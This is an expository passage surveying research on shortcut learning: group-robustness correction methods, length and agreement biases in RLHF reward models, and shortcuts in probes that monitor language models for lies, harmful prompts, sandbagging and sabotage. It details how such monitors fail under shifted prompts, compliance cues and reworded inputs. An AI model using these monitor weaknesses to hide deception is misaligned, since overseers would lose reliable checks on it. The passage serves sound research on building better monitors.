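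The averages also cover problems other than shortcuts. Nearly half of DFR's 6.3-point advantage over standard training comes from CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset on which DFR scored 75.8% and standard training scored 41.7%. Yang and colleagues classify the main problems in that dataset as rare labels and rare patient groups, not a spurious correlation. Simply sampling the classes equally during training raised the score to 74.3%.

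When Yang and colleagues added group labels to the training data, Group DRO improved greatly, but JTT and standard training didn't benefit. Group labels in the validation data mattered less than earlier work had suggested. Across the methods, selecting models by worst-class accuracy did less than 2 points worse on average than selecting by worst-group accuracy. Selecting by balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies, also worked fairly well. It did only 0.9 points worse than worst-class accuracy in the comparison of stopping rules described earlier.

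Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. For example, a disease detector can find more of the sick patients in a neglected group by flagging more people overall, which also produces more false alarms.

### Correcting a model with eight minority examples

Delzer and Bender tested correction methods with far less data, and kept the spurious correlation in the validation set. They used five image datasets:

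| Task | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|
| Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| Is the person blond? | Sex |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Is an ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets had two versions, one with a single minority group and one with two. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle dataset was unchanged, with 1,507 images and at least 93 training examples per group.

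For each of the nine versions, they trained one network in the standard way and then tried to correct it with five methods. These included DFR, Group DRO and two methods that use the attribute's direction in the network's activations. P-ClArC removes differences along this direction, as described earlier, and then trains the later layers a little more. RR-ClArC trains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along the direction.

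The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), edits images to change the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit probably altered a spurious attribute, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with the original image's label. CFKD changes the data as well as the training procedure, but it doesn't need group labels.

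Averaging the results over the nine versions gives this ranking:

| Method | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest mean accuracy across groups on six of the nine versions. It failed on one version of the cancer dataset, where the mean stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited images but could not find the cause.

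The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, the researchers retrained the last layer on images from the original training set. For most versions they used 32 images, nearly all of which the network already classified correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On the follicle dataset, with 372 images for retraining, DFR raised mean accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage because it started from a network that had already fitted most of its training data.

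CFKD had a source of information that the other methods lacked. Its teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in this study it was a network trained on balanced data. The researchers also had a prior stake in CFKD, since Bender was the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced it and both were authors of a 2025 paper on it. The results are good evidence that new minority examples help when there are only eight to start with, but weaker evidence that CFKD would beat DFR given a proper held-out set.

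### Tuning with two validation examples

Delzer and Bender's warning about tuning applies to all these methods. If a minority group has only two validation images, measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model whose true accuracy in the group is still 30% after a correction has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 50 settings that are all this poor, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% is about 99%.

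In the experiments, the settings that did best in validation were not always the best on the test set. On one version of the blond-hair dataset, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC acted on layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with layer 6. On the follicle dataset, the P-ClArC model chosen by validation scored 76.6% on the test set, while another way of estimating the attribute's direction would have given 81.1%. Methods with many settings, such as RR-ClArC, offer more chances to pick a model that does well in validation by luck. Group DRO and DFR had fewer settings to search.

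Creating the group labels automatically added further problems. The researchers used SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps by similarity, to find the groups, but got usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Even these took a lot of manual work, and in one minority group only 20% of the labels were right. When they used SpRAy's labels to tune RR-ClArC on the follicle dataset, using validation accuracy to identify good models worked no better than chance.

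CFKD instead selects models by the share of edited images for which the teacher agrees that the correct answer has changed. This avoids relying on two validation images, but the measure would be misleading if the teacher were poor. If group labels are available, moving some minority examples from training to validation may be worthwhile, even though it leaves the model fewer to learn from.

### When standard training does as well

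In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, standard training was often competitive when the minority groups were not very small or when nobody had labelled them. The smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training data in MetaShift, compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds. On MetaShift, standard training scored 82.1%, slightly more than DFR, and the best method scored 85.1%. On MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset, standard training scored 68.6% and the best alternative scored 68.7%.

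On MultiNLI, no method without group labels beat standard training by more than half a point. But Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 11 points when Sagawa and colleagues had labels for the negation cue. A developer who already knows the cue may therefore gain more from labelling it than from trying methods that don't use labels.

Tuning can matter as much as the method. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds by carefully tuning standard training, while Yang and colleagues found 69.1% for standard training without group labels. A new method should therefore have to beat a standard model tuned just as carefully on the same validation data. If the developer has held-out examples from every group, retraining the last layer is a sensible next step because it is quick and leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

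None of these methods reliably helps with groups that are missing from the training data. On Living17, where the test images show kinds of animal absent from training, DFR scored 26.3% and standard training 27.7%. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections was generally more useful, and consistently raised worst-group accuracy in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

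## Shortcuts in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using people's judgments of which answer is better. They then train the language model to produce answers that get high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people's preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to score answers by their length, and the language model will learn to write long answers.

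### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This is the loss from the earlier logistic regression example, applied to the difference between two answers.

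Suppose a reward model has learned to score answers on quality, plus 0.5 points for every 100 words, so 200 extra words make up for one point of quality. Answer A is correct, has 100 words and gets 2 points for quality. Answer B contains an error, has 400 words and gets 1 point for quality. The totals are 2.5 for A and 3.0 for B, so under the Bradley-Terry formula A has a 38% chance of being preferred, compared with 73% without the length term.

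### Why a shortcut costs more here

Training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so the reward model's mistakes change the answers it has to score. This doesn't happen with an image classifier, whose mistakes have no effect on the photographs people give it.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength β. The best possible result then gives each answer a probability proportional to

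(probability under the starting model) × e^(score/β)

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. With β = 0.1, B's half-point lead in reward multiplies its odds by e^5, or about 148, which raises its probability to 94%.

Rare errors can matter just as much. If 1% of a language model's answers contained a cue that lifted their scores above all the others, the reward model's accuracy on a random sample of answers would hardly change. But if a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N), that answer has a 63% chance of containing the cue. Held-out accuracy measures the reward model's performance on the original pairs, and training moves the language model's answers away from those pairs.

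### Length, formatting and agreement

Length is the best-known shortcut in reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites 2023 work by Singhal and colleagues, who found that the preferred answer was the longer one in 56–63% of pairs across several open datasets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

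The RM-Bench benchmark measures the effect of style with a shifted test. It pairs correct and incorrect answers to the same prompts, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. In "Easy" pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in "Normal" pairs the styles match, and in "Hard" pairs the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A model that judges only content should score about the same on all three.

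In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter reward model that led another benchmark, RewardBench, in December 2025. It scored 96.6% on RewardBench and 92.8% on the Easy pairs, but 52.4% on the Hard pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A smaller model, FsfairX, scored a long answer that used bold text and invented an "autumn hormone" slightly higher than a short, correct explanation of why leaves change colour.

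Reward models can also learn to favour agreement with the user if most of the preferred answers in the training data agree with the prompt (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*).

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the prompt. This suggests that penalising length could encourage agreement, although the finding concerns language models' answers rather than reward models' scores.

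### Why more preference data doesn't help

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how these shortcuts arise in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit score is β times the log of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before.

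Consider one core feature and one spurious feature, scaled so that the squared difference between the two answers averages 1 for each. When score differences are small, the result that Moya and colleagues derived reduces to

weight on the spurious feature ∝ μ_s − ρμ_c

Here μ_c and μ_s are the average amounts by which preferred answers exceed rejected answers on the core and spurious features, and ρ is the average product of the two differences. If preferred answers are longer on average and ρ is zero, the model learns to favour longer answers.

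A model can give length a nonzero weight even when the dataset is balanced so that preferred and rejected answers have the same average length. If μ_s is zero but ρ and μ_c are positive, the weight is negative, so the model penalises length.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs. More data from the same source reduces random error in the weights, but the weights still approach a solution that uses the spurious feature.

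### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. They choose the "preferred" answer at random. Averaged over both choices, the loss on a tie with score difference m is

½ log(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log(1 + e^m)

This loss is smallest when m is zero, so training pushes the model to give both answers the same score. The core features are equal in a tie, so training on ties puts no direct pressure on their weights. In a simple case where ties make up half the data and their spurious features vary as much as those in ordinary pairs, the weight on the spurious features falls by at least half.

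The researchers tested this on a language model that recommended one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and lobby size, correlated with quality only in the training data.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
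| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties raised accuracy on both shifted tests without lowering it on familiar data. A model that ignored the spurious details should score about the same on both shifted tests, so the higher score on the test with the reversed correlation may mean that the tests differ in difficulty or that the ties overcorrected slightly.

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs first, then chose the ties whose two answers it scored most differently. On a similar hotel task with a reversed correlation, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones in training but fewer in testing. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected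 ties and 59.3% with random ones.

Both studies used spurious features that the researchers could control. With real preference data, someone has to find or write equally good answers. A reader discussing the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* raised the case where people pick ties using a careful but imperfect judgment of quality. Such ties can reduce reliance on cues that differ between the answers, but they can't correct errors in the judgment.

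### Separating quality from style

Other methods change the reward model's design or training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the model's internal representation into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. They use adversarial training, described earlier, to keep information about people's preferences out of the non-causal part. They report that this made the reward model less sensitive to length and agreement.

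However, this objective doesn't specify which features are spurious. If length helps predict preferences in the training data, the model can keep it in the causal part, although a penalty on the amount of information there may make this less likely.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under several assumptions, a model can use differences between raters to recover the legitimate factors without being told the spurious ones. The result holds if every rater uses all the legitimate factors and no spurious factor influences every rater. If every rater favours long answers, for example, the data can't show whether length is a bias or a legitimate factor.

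Ye and colleagues instead have the developer list the suspected shortcuts, such as length and tone. Part of their training loss penalises the squared correlation between the score and each listed feature, so the method can handle several shortcuts at once. But length is sometimes a real sign of quality. A complete proof is usually longer than one with missing steps, so forcing the correlation between length and score to zero would make the reward model undervalue complete proofs.

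### Correcting scores at inference time

A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each character in the response. Another is to estimate how the score varies with length, using local regression, and subtract that estimate. Shinoda and colleagues proposed a third method. It finds neurons whose activations correlate with length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and replaces those activations with their median values. This changes less than 2% of the neurons.

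They compared the three corrections on two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. These are the RM-Bench accuracies:

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM, regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| GRM, neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
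| FsfairX, regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

Regression almost removed the gap between Easy and Hard pairs for GRM, but reversed it for FsfairX, which then favoured the plainer answers. The neuron method barely changed either model. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that this method avoids the loss on Easy pairs, but a model that relied less on style would probably lose some accuracy there, because style points to the right answer in those pairs.

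When language models are trained with the corrected scores, the ranking of the methods depends on whether the final test favors longer answers. With FsfairX and Llama-3-8B, the neuron method raised the win rate against a reference model from 49.7% to 51.2%, while the length penalty lowered it to 46.9%. When the win rate was adjusted for length, the length penalty did best, with 44.0% compared with 39.5% for the neuron method and 37.8% for no correction.

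### Reweighting the preference pairs

Wang and colleagues change how much each training pair counts. They first train a reward model, then sample many slightly different versions of its parameters. For each training pair, they calculate a susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

The covariance is taken over the sampled versions. If versions that do better on a pair also tend to do better on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The researchers choose a target, such as better performance on Hard pairs and worse on Easy ones, calculate weights that should achieve it, and train again. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and averaged the results over five seeds:

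| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Weights from the three splits | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Weights from the splits in each of five subject areas | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17 with the first set of weights. But RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so RewardBench 2 is a better check for side effects. Scores on RewardBench 2 fell in both cases.

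Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the researchers could trace a drop in accuracy on safety questions to a small class of pairs, which they confirmed with an ablation. The weights also reduced the bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a Llama model, which suggests that they reflect properties of the data as well as of the original model.

### When one bias replaces another

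Most of these corrections target named features, but reward models usually use several correlated ones. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one can therefore make the language model exploit another, much as balancing one cue in UrbanCars exposed the other. They call this reward bias substitution.

They sort corrections by comparing the language models that result from training with the original and the corrected reward:

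| True quality of the answers | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A developer usually checks a correction on a fixed set of answers. If the correction subtracts the length effect estimated on those answers, their remaining length effect is zero by construction. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated only from such a set can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome also depends on the language model the developer trains.

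Removing a length bias from a reward model can increase overconfidence in one language model and reduce it in another. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.5 points per standard deviation of expressed confidence. Both features are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 1. RLHF then shifts average confidence by 0.5 plus the correlation between length and confidence, measured in standard deviations. If the correlation is −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedging, the two effects cancel and confidence stays the same. Removing the length term makes it rise by 0.5. If the correlation is +0.5, confidence rises by 1 with the length term and by 0.5 without it.

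To test for substitution in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They used four seeds for each penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
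| AUROC of confidence for separating right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, and agreement with users showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

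The experiment gives weaker evidence about the mechanism. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty could raise stated confidence directly, even if the reward model did not reward confidence. Accuracy also fell much more than confidence rose, which may be partly because the penalty removed useful content, a form of overcorrection. Training with penalties on both length and confidence would help separate these explanations. The result also comes from only one pairing of language model and reward model.

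Lamparth and colleagues also retested published corrections on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the regression method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled all prompts. But within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original. On school maths problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction. Using the corrected scores for best-of-N made results worse in some cases and better in others.

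They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, and two of these declines appeared in the researchers' own retests. Another twelve measured an improvement in the resulting language model's answers, but didn't report enough about other spurious features to rule out substitution. The rest didn't measure the effect on true quality after optimisation. The evidence for these corrections is therefore incomplete, but substitution did not necessarily occur in all of them. The impossibility proof shows that a fixed test set can mislead, but doesn't establish how often this happens.

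As a more reliable test, the researchers recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short RLHF run with at least two different starting models, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and agreement in the resulting answers. This can detect substitution only among the features the developer measures, and comparing averages can miss other changes, such as some answers becoming very short and others very long.

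## Shortcuts in detectors of lies and harmful prompts

Developers also use probes to monitor language models for lies and harmful requests. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can learn shortcuts too. Two studies used shifted test sets, simple baselines and edited inputs to look for shortcuts in these probes.

### Lie detectors and the system prompt

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put 1,486 yes-or-no questions to three language models. Each model answered every question twice, each time with a different system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's question). One prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The other gave the model a persona that rejects established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly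 as the assistant and wrongly as the persona.

They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the model was playing a character, because the user receives the same false claim either way. Detecting only an intent to deceive would require a different definition.

They then tested eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, making nine in total. With Llama 3.3 70B, six of the nine reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But every true answer came after the assistant prompt and every lie came after a persona prompt, so a probe that detected only the type of prompt would have had an AUROC of 1. The language model also gave the true answer a higher probability than the lie in 83% of pairs.

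To remove the first cue, the researchers inserted both answers after the same persona prompt. This also reversed two other cues, because the true answer was now less likely than the lie and went against the instruction to play the persona. Three further tests each set truth against one possible confounder:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a series of earlier questions in which wrong answers earn points, which makes a wrong answer to the next question more likely than the right one.
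- **Persona belief.** The system prompt introduces Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer is in parentheses, "(13)", and the wrong one follows the instruction, "[11]". Other examples swap the two kinds of bracket.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive examples:

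| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
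| A similar contrast, fitted by another method | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
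| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance. A score of 0.070 means that the probe ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the right answer that didn't in 93% of comparisons. Such a probe may still respond to truth, because truth and compliance always conflict in this test and the score shows only which affects the probe more. Testing pairs in which both answers use the requested brackets would show whether the probe distinguishes 13 from 11.

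The exception, which scores 0.956 on compliance, is an inverted probe. Its makers subtracted the activations for "No" from those for "Yes" in reply to "Are you being deceptive?", then reversed the direction, so that activations more like those for "No" count as more deceptive, because this had worked better in their own tests. Reversing a probe's scores turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so without the inversion this probe would score 0.804 with separate prompts, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.044 on compliance, much like the others.

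The probes might also have failed because the inserted answers were ones the model would not have written itself. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues inserted both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. Seven of the nine earlier probes did better there than with the shared persona prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Inserted answers therefore can't explain most of the failures. In the control, however, the true answer is again both the more likely one and the one that complies with the prompt.

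### Adding examples that break the cue

The new probe is trained on the same kinds of statement as the second probe in the table, plus questions that come with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled a lie. The language model assigns more than 99% probability to the wrong answer it was told to give, so a probe that relied on either likelihood or compliance would mislabel these examples. They make up a third of the training data and serve the same purpose as minority-group examples.

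Von Klinski and colleagues made three changes to the original true-or-false probe, and an ablation separates their effects:

| Version of the probe | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original, read at the last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the marker that ends the model's turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Also trained in a chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Also trained on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.975 | 1.000 |

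Most of the improvement with the shared prompt came from reading the activations at a different point, but the probe still tracked compliance, which only the added questions corrected. The last row leaves out chemical symbols, a topic missing from the earlier versions, so the new topic can't explain the gain.

The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are expected because the researchers chose the added examples so that those two cues would no longer predict truth. The 0.976 with the shared prompt is better evidence, because the training data contain only facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and no personas. But that test separates truth from the same two cues, so it gives little evidence about other cues. Its average also hides differences between personas. On another model, Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 but scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry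 Potter books.

Passing all three confounder tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work either. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 with separate prompts and at least 0.990 on each confounder test, but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. The researchers conclude that other confounders probably remain. The follow-up question may be one, because a model playing a flat-earther might treat "the Earth is round" as the lie, which would invert the scores. In the Nora test, by contrast, the model is only told of a private belief and need not express it.

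Results also varied between language models. On compliance, the probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt scored 0.032 with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. A developer therefore has to repeat the tests whenever the language model changes.

### Harmful prompts and word counts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They combined a harmful dataset with a harmless one, trained a probe on a language model's last-layer activations, and tested it on a held-out fifth of the data. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination and model.

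They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often each word or short phrase occurs. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so vocabulary alone nearly separated them. Like the results from classifiers given only one sentence of a pair, these results show that the data contain an easy cue, but not that the probe uses it.

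To test the probes directly, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its form, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless prompts. The table gives the probes' accuracy on prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The right answer is "harmful" in the first column and "harmless" in the other two:

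| Language model | Original prompts | Harmless, same form | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe flagged 79.4% of the harmless prompts that kept the original form, but only 4.0% after the paraphrase. The content was harmless both times, so the probe was reacting to the wording. The experiment lacks a control that paraphrases the harmful originals too, which would show whether the probe also uses content or depends almost entirely on form.

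The probes responded to certain words as well as to the form of a prompt. They flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set that includes questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

When asked directly, the language models themselves classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that knowledge. However, they tested the models on the ordinary datasets, where word counts also work well. Testing them on the harmless prompts in the original form would have been a fairer comparison.

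### Accuracy with only one class

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on new datasets. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.4% on held-out data but only 0.4% on AdvBench. On Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, it scored 94.6%.

AdvBench contains only harmful prompts and Dolly only harmless ones, so accuracy on either set is the share of scores that fall on the correct side of the probe's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, every harmful prompt scores −1 and every harmless one scores −3. Accuracy on the harmful set is then 0%, although a threshold of −2 would separate the two sets perfectly. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so computing it on the two sets together would show whether the probe no longer separates harmful from harmless prompts or only needs a different threshold.

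The published figures limit what the AUROC could have been. If a probe flags a share t of harmful prompts and a share f of harmless ones, then

t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For the Llama 70B probe, t is 0.004 and f is 0.054, so its AUROC for telling AdvBench from Dolly was between 0.004 and 0.946. The probe was useless at its threshold, but its ranking may have been anything from almost completely wrong to good. For the Llama 8B probe and the harmless prompts in the original form, the same calculation gives a range from 0.205 to 0.996, so that probe may have ranked nearly every harmful prompt above the harmless ones even though it flagged most of both.

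Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, later measured AUROC on a similar task. The study trained probes for five language models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then tested the probes on 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form.

| Measure | Ordinary requests | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
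| AUROC of word and character counts | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Harmful requests flagged by the probes | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged by the probes | 0–1% | 69–99% |

The probes lost much of their ability to rank requests but kept more than the word counts did, so they had learned something beyond vocabulary. Their thresholds failed more completely, with the Llama probe flagging 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing a new threshold from other matched pairs solved only part of the problem, leaving an average error of 23–33% across the two classes.

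Schwarz then trained classifiers on the matched pairs, using activations from three of the models. AUROC on held-out pairs rose to at least 0.980, but a classifier trained on word counts from the same pairs reached 0.955. Language models wrote the pairs and evidently left cues in the wording, so the high score may partly reflect a new shortcut. The activation classifiers transferred to two other collections of pairs, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982, though those collections may share some of the same cues.

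The probes' advantage over word counts also depends on the test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, whose prompts were written by other people, they scored 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640. Thresholds again transferred badly, as a threshold chosen to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of those in OR-Bench.

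Even AUROC needs careful interpretation when the test edits the input. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. If the edit had only removed information, AUROC should have fallen towards 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probes usually ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, so the edit probably also introduced a misleading difference between the classes.

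### Probes that generalise better

Whitening doesn't require someone to know what the cue might be, unlike matched training pairs and examples that break a cue. It rescales and recombines the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that this removes the max-margin solution's preference for large features.

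On synthetic data much like that used by Puli and colleagues, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise inputs than training examples, and still clearly helped when there were more. It also improved results on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. None of these experiments involved detectors of lies or harmful prompts. Whitening can't help much if the spurious attribute predicts the label as well as the core feature does, because it removes only the model's preference for larger features.

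Another approach trains the probe on only some directions in the activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. They split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. A language model read the examples at both ends of each component, described the contrast and rated how well it might carry over to other situations. The researchers kept the 19 highest-rated components and trained a new probe on those.

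AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Choosing components using labelled examples from the new tasks gave 0.929 and 0.832, so choosing by the ratings picked out most of the useful directions for the first task but few for the second. The study covers one language model and one training set.

More training data can also help, though its variety may matter less than expected. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained 640 probes for a large Qwen model and tested them on new sabotage scenarios. More training examples raised the AUROC of every type of probe. Spreading the same number of examples over more scenario families, up to 28, made little difference.

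A developer can also change what the language model reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify the input, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. They tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. To get an AUROC for datasets with only harmful prompts, they ranked the harmful prompts in every dataset against the same pool of harmless ones. This solves the threshold problem, but five of the nine datasets contain no harmless prompts of their own, so differences in style between sources could still help the probe.

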